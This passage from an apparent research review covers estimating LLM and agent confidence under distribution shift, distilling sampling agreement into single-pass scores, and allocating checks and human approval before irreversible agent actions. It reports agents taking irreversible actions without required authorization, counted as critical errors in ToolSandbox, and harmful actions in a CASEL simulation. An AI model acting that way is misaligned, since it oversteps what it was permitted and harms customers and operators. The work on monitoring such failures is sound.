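| Stated confidence, trained for correctness only | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Answer probability | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Linear probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Separate classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
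| Stated confidence, trained with the calibration reward | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Training with the calibration reward produced nearly perfect calibration on HotpotQA, but an average calibration error of 21 percentage points on the unfamiliar tasks. That was still the best result on those tasks, and about half the untrained model's error. The confidence ranking barely changed, so this error should be easier to correct than that of the separate classifier, whose ranking also got worse.

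A model trained on mathematics showed a similar pattern. Its ECE was 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 on five other datasets, and its AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.60. A version that first learned from 500 written examples of uncertainty analysis had an ECE of 0.18 on the other datasets, but it answered only 43.8% of those questions correctly, compared with 52.5% for the model trained for correctness alone.

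The model trained with the calibration reward also analyzed its uncertainty in writing before giving a confidence score. Without this analysis, its HotpotQA responses were less than half as long, but its ECE rose to 0.09 on HotpotQA and 0.26 on the unfamiliar tasks. Prompting the model trained only for correctness to write the same analysis lowered its ECE on unfamiliar tasks only from 0.46 to 0.39, so most of the benefit came from the reward rather than the analysis.

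Training did not remove the contradictions that Wang and Stengel-Eskin describe. On HotpotQA, the model's confidences in rival answers to the same question added up to about 1, as they should. On unfamiliar datasets, they often added up to more than 1.

### Probes that learn the training topic

A probe learns whatever pattern in the activations best separates right answers from wrong ones in its training data. With trivia questions, that pattern might partly reflect whether a question mentions an obscure person. This would help the probe predict errors on other trivia questions but not on algebra problems.

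Yang and colleagues tested how well probes transfer across three models and seven datasets in three domains: factual knowledge (TriviaQA and SimpleQA), mathematics (GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME) and general exams (MMLU and GPQA). Each probe used only the activations for the question to estimate the share of the model's attempts that would be correct. The researchers measured the true share from 100 attempts per question.

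The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better, averaged over the three models. It also shows agreement among ten sampled answers, which needs no training. The averages leave out probes trained on SimpleQA, except when those probes were tested on SimpleQA.

| Test questions | Probe trained on the same dataset | Probe from the same domain | Probes from other domains | Agreement, ten samples |
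|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.110 | – | 0.234 | 0.127 |
| SimpleQA | 0.023 | 0.063 | 0.535 | 0.119 |
| GSM8K | 0.034 | 0.046 | 0.132 | 0.024 |
| MATH-500 | 0.035 | 0.059 | 0.125 | 0.041 |
| AIME | 0.088 | 0.149 | 0.177 | 0.092 |
| MMLU | 0.096 | 0.173 | 0.121 | 0.090 |
| GPQA | 0.137 | 0.140 | 0.159 | 0.166 |

Probes did worse on every dataset when trained on another domain. Their performance usually dropped less when they were trained on a different dataset from the same domain, although a probe trained on GPQA did poorly on MMLU. GPQA supplied only 348 training questions, which may be part of the reason.

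The models answered only 2% to 4% of SimpleQA questions correctly, so a probe trained on SimpleQA learns to give almost every question a score near zero. With gpt-oss-20b, this probe had a Brier score of 0.85 on GSM8K, where the model was right 96% of the time. A constant score of 0.04 would have done about as badly. A probe trained on GSM8K had a Brier score of 0.86 on SimpleQA. A probe can therefore learn how hard its training questions were and score much easier or harder questions as if they were equally difficult.

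A good result in a new domain can be luck. For gpt-oss-20b, a probe trained on MMLU did about as well on GSM8K and MATH-500 as probes trained on those datasets. But the model solved about 96% of the problems in each dataset, so almost any probe that gave high scores would have done well.

Training on more varied questions can prevent some of the worst failures. A probe for gpt-oss-20b trained on both TriviaQA and GSM8K had a Brier score of 0.07 on SimpleQA, compared with 0.86 for one trained on GSM8K alone. The mixed training also improved the gpt-oss-20b probe's results on MMLU and GPQA, but it made the Qwen3-8B probe's results worse on both.

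Another safeguard is to use a probe only when its confidence passes a threshold. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) set such thresholds using conformal prediction, which uses marked cases to guarantee a chosen accuracy. The guarantee requires the marked cases and the new ones to be exchangeable, which roughly means their order carries no information. The self-service page in the opening example would break this condition. A threshold that had guaranteed 80% accuracy could then let through answers that were right half the time.

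Ashok and May trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to predict which answer the model would reach after reasoning, so that it could skip the reasoning when the probe was confident. On average, this caused no loss of accuracy on familiar datasets and a 2.3% loss on unseen datasets with the same kind of task. The probes predicted what the model would answer but failed to predict which answers would be wrong, so their good transfer is weak evidence that confidence scores would transfer as well.

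### Whether sampling holds up better

Agreement between samples has an advantage under distribution shift because it can rank cases without being fitted to marked answers. In Yang and colleagues' results, ten-sample agreement beat probes trained on other domains on six of the seven datasets. But probes trained on the same dataset beat agreement on five of the seven, with a tiny fraction of the compute. The comparison is indirect because Yang and colleagues report the two sets of results separately, but both methods had to predict the same success rates on the same questions.

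The raw share of sampled answers that match isn't always a good estimate of the probability that an answer is correct. On SimpleQA, a Brier score of 0.119 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.35, and almost all of that error must be overconfidence because the models were so rarely right. Taking more samples can fail to help. For gpt-oss-20b on TriviaQA, the Brier score worsened slightly, from 0.127 with five samples to 0.141 with 20.

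An operator could fit a correction that lowers agreement scores to suit obscure facts, but the corrected scores would then be too low for arithmetic. Suppose that when eight of ten samples agree, the answer is right 85% of the time on easy questions and 35% of the time on hard ones. The same change in the mix of questions as in the opening calculation then reduces accuracy at that level of agreement from 80% to 50%.

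A single-pass score not fitted to marked answers also has no correction that can become outdated. For gpt-oss-20b, the confidence the model stated from the question alone beat ten-sample agreement on TriviaQA and MATH-500 and tied with it on GPQA. It did worse on the other four datasets, most clearly on SimpleQA, where it scored 0.189 against 0.062 for agreement (lower is better). For Qwen3-8B, agreement was better on all seven. Sampling's advantage over transferred probes therefore comes partly from not needing training, and the stated confidence of some models shares this advantage.

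Sampling can't reveal that the shop's return policy has changed, because every sample follows the old instructions. It also misses self-consistent errors, because all the samples come from the same parameters.

Older results on ensembles don't carry over to repeated sampling from one language model. Ovadia and colleagues tested ensembles of ten networks, each trained separately from a different random starting point. Ensembles gave the best results on most measures under distribution shift, and five networks provided most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single image network did not help in the same way, so the gain did not come from size alone. Separately trained networks can learn different patterns from the same data and disagree on an unfamiliar case, whereas repeated samples from one language model differ only in their randomly chosen tokens.

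Even ensembles got worse as the shift from the training data grew, and Johnson and colleagues' test with scrambled images showed that separately trained models can still agree with each other. For a language model, the closest equivalent to an ensemble is a group of separately trained models, and building one costs much more than drawing ten samples from a single model.

Few of these studies compare sampling and single-pass scores under the same shift. Damani and colleagues' main results do not include agreement as a confidence score, so they don't show whether it would have beaten the trained stated confidence on unfamiliar tasks. But they found that combining the two, by weighting each sampled answer by its stated confidence, gave higher average accuracy than a plain majority vote across HotpotQA and the six unfamiliar datasets. Althoubi found no such benefit, perhaps because the models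 in that study had not been trained to state calibrated confidences.

### When the model itself changes

Operators also have to consider changes to the model. Developers increasingly use on-policy distillation, in which a model writes an answer and then learns to match the token probabilities that a teacher gives to the same text. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies versions in which the teacher is the same model with extra information in its prompt, such as a correct solution.

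A teacher that has seen the solution is a poor guide to confidence. It gives a high probability to text such as "Confidence: 1.0", and the model learns to write the same number even though it won't have the solution when deployed. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the teacher's extra information helps on average, the teacher's chance of success overestimates the model's own.

The paper tested two forms of distillation on chemistry questions and tool-use tasks, with Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B. Average stated confidence rose in all eight comparisons, to as high as 0.996. In the paper's figures, accuracy rose by more than confidence each time, so the gap between them narrowed, although the paper describes the rise in confidence as worsening overconfidence. Distillation had mixed effects on how well confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones. For Qwen3-8B on tool use, the chance that a right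 answer got a strictly higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.40 to 0.09 after one form of distillation, because almost every answer then had a confidence near 1.

A correction for overconfidence can become harmful after further training, even if that training makes the model less overconfident. Before distillation, Qwen3-8B stated an average confidence of 89.7% on the chemistry questions and got 31.0% of them right. An operator could have corrected for this by subtracting 58.7 percentage points. After one form of distillation, average confidence was 93.5% and accuracy was 80.6%. The old correction would then lower average confidence to 34.8%, and an agent that relied on it would ask for help far too often.

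Distillation on one kind of task can also affect confidence on another. The table shows the ECE of stated confidence before distillation and after distillation on either the kind of task being tested or the other kind. The adjusted version replaces the confidence in the training text with the model's own success rate.

| Model and test tasks | Before | Distilled, same tasks | Distilled, other tasks | Adjusted, same tasks | Adjusted, other tasks |
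|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | 0.587 | 0.486 | 0.599 | 0.266 | 0.358 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 0.324 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.228 | 0.307 |
| Olmo-3-7B, chemistry | 0.492 | 0.429 | 0.574 | 0.176 | 0.371 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 0.367 | 0.304 | 0.381 | 0.177 | 0.320 |

Ordinary distillation on the other kind of task made calibration slightly worse in three cases and clearly worse in the fourth. Every accuracy in the tool-use test is a multiple of 1/68, which suggests that the test had only 68 tasks, so the small differences there mean little.

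The adjusted version did better throughout, but it lost much of its benefit on the kind of task it had not trained on. When Qwen3-8B had trained on chemistry, its average confidence on tool use was 95% and its accuracy was 65%, almost as overconfident as before any training. When it had trained on tool use, its average confidence on chemistry was 33%, below its accuracy of 44%, but its ECE was 0.358. Since the averages were only 11 points apart, the model must have been too confident in some answers and not confident enough in others, which raising or lowering all its confidences by the same amount would not fix.

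Zhang and colleagues also trained models on the two kinds of task in sequence and report that the adjusted version prevents a model from forgetting its calibration. However, they tested each model only on the kind of task it had learned last, so they did not measure whether it stayed calibrated on the earlier kind.

Users of commercial models face a similar problem when they move to a new version. Developers provide few calibration figures, so outside tests are often the only public evidence. On the same chemistry questions, Zhang and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.027 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose average confidence was 99.7% and accuracy 71.9%. GPT-5.2 was slightly underconfident, with an average confidence of 60.8% and an accuracy of 63.3%, while GPT-5.4 was overconfident, with an average confidence of 80.2% and an accuracy of 72.9%. A correction that raised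 GPT-5.2's confidence to match its accuracy would have made GPT-5.4's overconfidence worse.

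## Training one pass to predict what sampling would show

Repeated sampling costs too much to run on every task, but an operator can do it once, before deployment, and train a predictor of the result. Machine-learning papers call this distillation, in which a cheap "student" learns to reproduce the output of an expensive "teacher". For agreement between samples, the procedure has five steps:

1. Collect several hundred questions like those the agent will meet. They don't need an answer key.
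2. Have the model answer each question at least twice, and record whether the answers match.
3. Train a predictor of agreement from what a single run provides. This can be a probe on the activations, a small model that reads the text, or the agent's own model, trained to state the number.
4. Recalibrate the predictor on questions that were not used to train it.
5. In service, generate one answer and compute its score.

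Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) was an early related method, but it learned to predict the share of sampled answers that were correct, so training it required an answer key. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) applied the idea to agreement among sampled answers. The method computes the answers' semantic entropy, labels it high or low, and trains a linear probe to predict the label from the model's activations. The probe can use activations from before the model starts its answer. *SEReDeEP* (2025) later proposed using such probes to check models that answer from retrieved documents. A semantic entropy probe outputs the chance of high entropy, not the chance that the answer is right, so the refund agent could not compare that number with a threshold of 0.9.

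### Why one extra answer is enough

Measuring semantic entropy takes many samples per training question. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) shows that two answers can be enough, using a method called BASC.

Let s be the chance that a fresh answer would match the one the model gave, and let B be 1 if a second answer does match and 0 if it doesn't. For a single question B is a very noisy estimate of s. But calibration only requires the average of s among answers with the same score u, and since B equals s on average,

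E[B | u] = E[s | u]

Suppose 100 answers have a token-probability score of about 0.9, and a second answer to the same question matches the first in 62 cases. Average agreement at that score is then about 0.62, give or take 0.05, but s is still unknown for each question.

Johnson and colleagues also trained on pairs of answers, but their pairs came from the process the model was trained to predict. Here the model writes both answers, so a pair provides information only about the model's consistency.

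### Isotonic regression and its guarantee

BASC can start from an existing score, such as length-corrected token probability, or from a probe trained to predict whether second answers will match. Isotonic regression then turns either score into a probability by finding the non-decreasing step function that best fits the yes/no outcomes.

Suppose five answers have scores of 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95, and comparing each with a second answer to the same question gives no match, match, no match, match and match. Agreement falls from 1 to 0 between the scores of 0.70 and 0.80, so the method groups those two answers and gives both the average, 0.5. The corrected values are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. A new answer takes the value of the nearest old score, so 0.72 becomes 0.5. With hundreds of answers, many usually share each value, and the values are less extreme. Unlike temperature scaling, the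 method can lower some scores and raise others by any amount, but it can't reverse their order.

Zollo and colleagues prove that the average gap between the corrected score and true agreement approaches zero as the number of calibration questions n grows. This holds for any starting score, even a useless one, if new questions come from the same population as the calibration questions. Their bound on the gap shrinks roughly as n^(−1/6), so halving it takes about 64 times as many questions. The bound is not tight at the few hundred questions they used.

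The guarantee covers only calibration against agreement. Calibration error against correct answers is at most the error against agreement plus the average gap between agreement and correctness at each score. More unlabeled questions can reduce only the error against agreement.

### Results on single questions

Zollo and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters on mathematics and factual questions. Each dataset had 1,000 questions, 400 of them for fitting. The table shows averages across 36 combinations of model and dataset.

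| Score | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
| Stated confidence | 0.268 | 0.281 | 0.635 |
| Token probability, recalibrated on agreement | 0.069 | 0.167 | 0.647 |
| Probe trained on agreement, two answers per question | 0.083 | 0.162 | 0.685 |
| Probe trained on agreement, five answers per question | 0.084 | 0.159 | 0.708 |
| Probe trained on correctness | 0.051 | 0.147 | 0.732 |
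| Agreement among 100 samples in service | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 |

The students matched sampling on calibration but not on ranking. Their ECE was slightly lower than the 100 samples' ECE, probably in part because overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel when a score separates answers less finely. Using correct answers as labels raised AUROC only to 0.732, so the agreement labels were not the main obstacle. Either the activations don't contain the missing information or 400 questions are too few to extract it.

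Training and recalibrating the two-answer version of BASC took only 800 generations, and its ECE was lower than that of two other predictors trained on ten times as many. However, those two had no separate recalibration step, and BASC's own ECE roughly doubled without one. Another version ran the question and answer through a separate small model and used that model's activations instead. It did about as well as the five-answer probe, so an operator can apply BASC to a commercial model that returns only text.

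Zollo and colleagues also fitted the scores on one dataset or group of languages and tested them on another. This shift raised the ECE of the two-answer probe from 0.046 to 0.095 on the two mathematics datasets and from 0.119 to 0.157 on the three factual ones. The ECE of agreement among 100 samples stayed at about 0.04 on mathematics and 0.14 on factual questions. Recalibrated token probability was the best calibrated of the agreement-trained scores on familiar questions, but on unfamiliar mathematics its ECE was 0.140, worse than the 0.101 of plain token probability.

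### Teaching a small model to state the result

The model can also be its own student, so no separate predictor is needed. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried this with Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model. Before training, the model stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of 1,000 trivia questions but answered only 57.2% correctly. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.554.

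Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 other trivia questions and counted the correct ones. The count set a target confidence, from 5% if none were correct to 95% if all ten were. Cacioli then trained the model to write its most common answer followed by the target confidence. Although the paper calls the count self-consistency, it measures how often the model is correct, which requires an answer key. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the same target, a stated confidence that matches accuracy over repeated samples, and note that the model can't compute it without an outside source of truth.

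Cacioli's preregistered plan kept only questions whose most common answer was right, so that the model would not learn wrong answers. The plan failed, with AUROC falling to 0.509 and accuracy to 49.6%. The filter had removed 893 questions, including nearly all those with low targets, so the model could fit the remaining data by almost always stating 95%.

After seeing the failure, Cacioli put those questions back, which raised AUROC to 0.774, compared with 0.701 for the entropy of the untrained model's first token. In a control that shuffled the targets among the questions, AUROC was 0.501, so the improvement did not come from practice with the format. Accuracy still fell, to 49.7%. The filter had not prevented the same loss, so the wrong answers in the unfiltered data were probably not the main cause of the drop.

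The repaired model wrote 5% for about half the questions and 95% for the other half. It was right on 22.3% of the first group and 77.1% of the second. The refund agent needs a probability above 0.9 that an answer is right, so it could not act on either group.

Cacioli compares the trained statement's AUROC of 0.774 with 0.999 for ten samples, and concludes that the statement recovers about 77.5% of the signal. But the 0.999 comes from counting correct samples with the answer key, which a deployed agent doesn't have. The ratio also includes the 0.5 expected from guessing. Measured from 0.5, the share is 55%. A more useful comparison is a probe on the untrained model's activations, which scored 0.805 at the position chosen as primary and 0.837 at the best of six positions. The result also comes from one model and one training run, so it needs replication.

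### A probe as the teacher

In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a probe to produce the training targets. They trained the probe on trivia answers marked right or wrong, using the activations just before the final answer. They then had a reasoning model answer each training question 20 times and replaced the confidence in each response with the probe's score. They discarded responses whose wording didn't fit the new number and trained the base version of the model on the rest.

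For comparison, they trained other students with the same procedure but different labels. The table shows the results on three factual datasets not used in training.

| Label | Qwen3-14B, ECE | Qwen3-14B, AUROC | Ministral-3-8B, ECE | Ministral-3-8B, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 0.542 | 0.715 | 0.634 | 0.636 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.236 | 0.753 | 0.169 | 0.722 |
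| Share of correct samples | 0.227 | 0.747 | 0.251 | 0.734 |
| Probe score of each response | 0.113 | 0.783 | 0.140 | 0.783 |
| Average probe score for the question | 0.099 | 0.785 | 0.089 | 0.789 |

Agreement labels greatly improved calibration without an answer key. On Ministral, they gave better calibration than labels based on the share of correct samples. The probe's labels gave still better calibration on both models.

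This is surprising because the share of correct samples was a more accurate estimate of a question's true success rate than the probe's score. Xi and colleagues suggest that the probe's labels are easier to learn. The probe computes its score from the model's activations, so the student can compute something similar for a new question. The share of correct samples also varies for reasons that the activations don't encode, and the student can only memorize that variation.

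Two hybrid students support this explanation. With Qwen3-14B, a student trained on the success-rate values, reassigned to follow the probe's ranking of the training examples, had an ECE of 0.145, much closer to the probe-trained student's 0.113. A student trained on the probe's values, reassigned to follow the success-rate ranking, had an ECE of 0.233, no better than the student trained on the original success-rate labels. Nearly all of the benefit of the probe's ranking came from questions the model almost never answered correctly.

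The probe may not be the best source of labels for every purpose. ConfTuner, which trains the final confidence directly on correctness, had a higher AUROC on the unfamiliar datasets (0.815), though its ECE was 0.125. When its responses also stated a confidence within the reasoning, that number differed from the final one by more than 20 points in 28% of cases, compared with 0.1% for the student trained on the probe's scores.

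### What the student inherits

A student trained on agreement learns to be confident in errors that the model repeats, because a repeated error gets the same agreement label as a well-known fact. Tan and colleagues' probes could detect many of these self-consistent errors because they were trained on answers marked right or wrong. Correctness labels don't fully solve the problem, though. In a multiple-choice test by Xi and colleagues, every confidence source still averaged between 0.65 and 0.89 when the model gave the same wrong answer under all four orderings of the options.

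The student also learns mistakes in measuring agreement. On 13.4% of questions, the probe's score was far higher than the agreement label. The label underestimated accuracy on these questions by 0.38 on average, and the student trained on agreement repeated the underestimate. Grouping errors may explain some of the label's underestimate, since differently worded correct answers can end up in separate groups.

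The student is less reliable on questions unlike those it was trained on. Xi and colleagues' best Qwen student had an ECE of 0.012 on the trivia dataset used for training and 0.099 on the other three datasets. On mathematics, the original probe still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities were wrong. Cacioli's repaired model had an AUROC of 0.774 on trivia but 0.616 on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU.

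The labels describe the model that wrote the samples. Training that same model to predict them changes its weights, which can make the labels outdated. Gemma's accuracy fell by 7.5 percentage points, so its labels partly described abilities it had lost. Training a separate probe leaves the model's answers unchanged, but the probe still needs checking after a model update. Repeating BASC's 800 generations takes little effort compared with having people mark a new set of answers.

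### How much of the benefit comes back

Low calibration error is not enough to show that a student has recovered the benefit of sampling, because a constant score can achieve it too. A better measure is how much of the improvement in ranking remains:

share recovered = (student − untrained single-pass score) / (sampling − untrained single-pass score)

With the AUROCs from Zollo and colleagues, and token probability as the untrained score, this share is 17% for the probe trained on two answers per question, 29% for the probe trained on five, and 43% for the probe trained on correctness. These shares compare one answer with 100 samples. They might be higher against the five or ten samples that an operator could realistically run.

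Another test of a trained student is whether real samples still improve predictions once its single-pass score is known. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) ran a related test, combining untrained scores to predict when majority voting would fail. A single answer's uncertainty had an area under the precision-recall curve (higher is better) of about 0.42, compared with 0.78 for agreement among samples. Adding uncertainty to agreement tended to help, but with only 198 questions the gains were within the margin of error.

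A student of this kind cannot replace everything sampling does, because sampling several answers also allows a majority vote, which can correct a wrong answer. Xi and colleagues' probe could not outperform such a vote when choosing among answers to the same question. Its AUROC within a question was only about 0.65, because it mostly distinguished questions the model can answer from those it can't.

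### Tests on whole agent runs

The experiments by Zollo, Cacioli and Xi and their colleagues all use single questions with short answers. Even ordinary sampling has been tested little on agents. In August 2026, Bouchard and Chauhan knew of no earlier study that systematically compared token-probability, sampling and self-assessment methods across agents under matched conditions.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) is the closest test of distillation on whole runs. In the main experiment, a Qwen2.5-7B agent attempted each training task six times in ALFWorld, a simulated household, and at every step stated the probability that the attempt would succeed. Part of the reward for each step came from the squared-error rule that Damani and colleagues used, applied here to whether the attempt eventually succeeded. All six attempts look the same to the agent at the first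 step, so if two of them succeed, the confidence that scores best on average is 1/3, the task's success rate across the runs. Training therefore uses repeated runs, labeled by task success rather than agreement, to teach the agent a number that it can state from one run once deployed.

Four versions of the reward raised AUROC over the first three steps by 0.05 to 0.10. A control trained only to write the confidence in the right format gained 0.02, which could be chance. ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent completed as many tasks as before.

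Most of the improvement came from recognizing hard tasks at the first step. The agent was much less able to tell successful attempts from failed ones at the same task. Xi and colleagues found the same weakness among answers to the same question. Such a score is more useful for deciding whether to start a task than for noticing when a run has gone wrong.

Hathidara also trained the model on recorded runs, and simple cues again performed well compared with its stated confidence. A predictor using only the step number and output length reached an AUROC of 0.787 in ALFWorld and 0.855 in TextWorld, a set of text-based games, compared with 0.681 and 0.722 for stated confidence. In WebShop, a simulated online store, stated confidence did better, at 0.850 compared with 0.799. Hathidara's baselines did not include agreement between repeated runs, so we don't know how much of sampling's benefit this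 training recovers.

Agreement labels would suit only some agents. In a simulator that checks whether the task succeeded, success is a better label, and the simulator already provides it. In live customer service, the agent usually can't run the same task twice. Research tasks are more promising because the agent can repeat them safely and they often have no answer key. Two runs on each of 400 tasks, at 40 steps per run, would take 32,000 steps. The operator would also need a reliable way to judge whether two reports reach the same conclusion.

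## Choosing a method when runs are costly or actions cannot be undone

An operator has to decide when one run is enough and when to do more. In the tests by Li and colleagues, an attempt at a BrowseComp question averaged about 32 steps, so four attempts take about 126. Running the attempts in parallel shortens the delay, but the user still waits for the slowest one.

Nearly all the cost of Bouchard and Chauhan's agreement scores came from the three extra runs, since using a Gemini model to compare outcomes cost only about $0.002 per task. Using fewer runs weakens the score. On the τ²-bench tasks, agreement of outcomes had an average AUROC of 0.68 with three extra runs and 0.63 with one, which was slightly worse than counting the turns in the original run.

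Side effects put a stricter limit on repeated runs, since an operator can't send ten emails or pay ten refunds to see whether the attempts match. Operators can check for disagreement without taking the action, but each method of doing so is incomplete.

### Resampling the next action

Software can pause the agent just before it acts and sample the next action several times without executing any of the samples. If eight of ten samples are refunds for order 1001 and two are refunds for order 1002, the agent should check which order is correct before issuing the refund.

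An agent sampled several times at the same point often proposes nearly the same action each time. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) examined an agent's next-action probabilities at 53 points where nothing had gone wrong with its tools. At 31 of them the entropy was below 0.01 nats, so the most likely action had a probability above 99.8%. Ten samples at such a point would almost always match, whether or not the action was right. In Bouchard and Chauhan's resampling test, the new action had the same name as the recorded one 92% of the time, and this agreement barely predicted success.

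Because the software never executes the samples, it can't show whether two different actions would lead to the same result, or whether the agent would notice and repair a mistake. The samples also all follow from the same earlier steps. If the agent identified the wrong customer at step 2, all ten samples will probably propose paying that customer. Repeating the read-only lookups from the start, and stopping each attempt before the payment, can expose such a mistake but requires more model calls and lookups.

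*Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit* (2026) uses resampling to choose actions for a software agent. At each step the model proposes 16 candidates. If at least two would write code, the agent executes a proposal that agrees with others. Otherwise it favors a step unlike its recent ones. This rule always selects something to execute, so it offers no protection when all 16 proposals contain the same mistake.

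### Running in a copy of the environment

An agent can test an action in a copy of its environment before taking it in the real one. In *LEAP* (2026), software executes a draft model's proposed tool calls in a copy, and the main model then generates its own action at each point. The software keeps only the results that come before the first proposal that doesn't exactly match the main model's action. The purpose is speed, but an operator could use the same mechanism as a safety check.

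Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, used copies to find out what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. They worked in ToolSandbox, a benchmark for tool use over several turns. At each of 1,036 decision points, they made a copy for every permitted kind of action: asking the user, searching, making a reversible change or making an irreversible one. The agent took one turn of that kind and then finished the task as usual. They scored each outcome as

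utility = success − λ × interaction cost − η × critical error

where a critical error is an irreversible action without the required authorization, and λ and η set the penalties.

A cautious next step can still be followed by a harmful one. When the agent's next action was to ask the user, 4.3% of runs ended in a critical error, compared with 3.7% when its next action was an irreversible change. Only 218 decision points allowed an irreversible change, too few to conclude that asking is riskier.

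Liu and colleagues trained a small model on these outcomes to choose the agent's next kind of action, which raised ToolSandbox's overall score by up to 0.058. They ran each alternative only once, and they prove that training on single trials can teach a model to rank the alternatives wrongly. Suppose acting without asking saves $1 nine times out of ten and loses $50 the tenth time. Acting looks better in most single trials, although it loses $4.10 on average.

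A benchmark can copy its whole environment because its users and services are simulated. A shop can copy its own database, but not the customer's mailbox or the bank's fraud check. Any outdated record in the database will also be in the copy, and the real environment may change before the agent acts.

### Comparing plans

The agent can also write several plans and compare them before it calls any tool that changes something. This takes little compute. If the plans conflict, for example if three are for a refund and one is for an exchange, the request needs clarifying.

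A plan written at the start can't include what the agent's lookups will return. Four plans may all say "refund the customer's latest order" and then depend on the same wrong customer record. The agent may also abandon its plan, as Li and colleagues' research agents often did. Comparing plans is more useful once the agent has finished its lookups and can name the recipient and the amount. The comparison should include those details, because two plans that list the same tools can still lead to refunds for different people.

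### Matching the check to the action

A rule based only on confidence treats two actions with the same chance of error alike, even when their expected losses differ. A 20% chance of error matters little for a search that costs 10 cents to repeat, since the expected loss is 2 cents. For a 50-dollar refund, the expected loss is 10 dollars.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, compared rules for allocating checks in a simulation. Each run had 20 actions, and overall 58% of actions were read-only, 28% reversible and 14% irreversible. The software could verify any action, try a reversible change in a sandbox or ask a person to approve a high-stakes irreversible one. The researchers assumed that verification leaves 42% of the original chance of failure, a sandbox trial 15% and human approval 4%. All the rules in the table except "no checks" used the same amount of computation.

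| Rule | Runs with a serious harmful action | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 32.8% | 0% |
| Verify the least confident actions | 19.3% | 0% |
| Strongest available check for the least confident actions | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| Strongest available check for the highest expected losses | 5.8% | 12.6% |
| Check with the lowest total of remaining loss and cost | 7.0% | 8.7% |

Using expected loss instead of confidence cut harmful runs by more than half. When verification was the only check, the last rule's share of harmful runs rose to 15.5%, so most of its benefit came from matching the check to the action. Zhang and colleagues also tried giving each run a risk budget, but this raised the share to 11.8% because, once the budget was full, the software used checks on low-risk actions late in the run.

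The simulation assumes what effects the checks have, so its results don't show how well they work in practice. It also uses well-calibrated failure probabilities, which an operator can't assume they will have. Bouchard and Chauhan computed their scores only after runs had finished. They warn that using such a score to permit state-changing actions without testing it on the operator's own model and domain could create false assurance.

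### Rechecking only the doubtful runs

When tasks are safe to repeat, an operator can save computation by working in two stages. Every task runs once, and the 30% with the lowest confidence get three more runs. This averages 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.9 runs per task, instead of 4.

How much this saves depends on how well the first score identifies failed runs. Li and colleagues tested this by flagging research runs whose stated confidence was below 0.8 or 0.9. In the table, precision is the share of flagged runs that failed, and recall is the share of failed runs that were flagged. The figures are averages over the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, where 62% of runs failed on average.

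| Threshold | Precision, halfway | Recall, halfway | Precision, end | Recall, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.76 |

At the halfway point of a run, the 0.9 threshold catches almost every failure only because it flags about 93% of all runs. Flagging every run would give a precision of 0.62 and a recall of 1.

Applied at the end of a run, the 0.8 threshold flags about 30% of runs (0.46 × 0.62 / 0.95), the same share as in the two-stage scheme. Out of 1,000 runs, 620 would fail and the software would flag 300, including 285 of the failures. The other 335 failures have a confidence of at least 0.8, so the software never rechecks them. Even if the extra runs repaired all 285 flagged failures, the success rate would rise only from 38% to 66.5%, and using ten extra runs instead of three would not raise that limit.

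The 0.9 threshold leaves about 149 failures unchecked but flags 54% of runs, which raises the average to 2.6 runs per task. An operator can also rerun a random 5% of the confident tasks to find out what the scheme misses. In the 30% scheme, this adds 0.7 × 0.05 × 3, or about 0.1 runs per task. Disagreement among these runs would reveal errors that vary from run to run, but finding errors that repeat still requires marked answers.

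### Stopping when the answers agree

Adaptive sampling chooses the number of runs based on the answers so far. A simple version runs the task twice and adds a third run only if the two answers differ. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives one of them 90% of the time. Two runs match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so the rule uses 2.18 runs on average. It always returns the same answer as a majority vote over three runs, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree.

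The rule also stops early on errors that the model repeats. If the model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, the first two runs match in about 90% of cases, and the rule returns the wrong answer 99.3% of the time. Any rule that stops at agreement would have accepted the unanimous wrong answers in Wang's tests on company filings.

Early stopping makes raw agreement harder to interpret. Every task that stops after two runs has 100% agreement, but two runs will agree half the time even when the model is split evenly between two answers. An operator should therefore measure accuracy separately for tasks that stopped after two runs and tasks that needed three.

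### Conformal thresholds and dependent steps

An operator may want a threshold that catches a chosen share of failures. Conformal prediction can set one from past cases:

1. Collect the confidence scores of n past runs that failed.
2. Sort them from lowest to highest.
3. To catch at least 90% of failures, set the threshold at the score in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. Flag any new run that scores at or below it.

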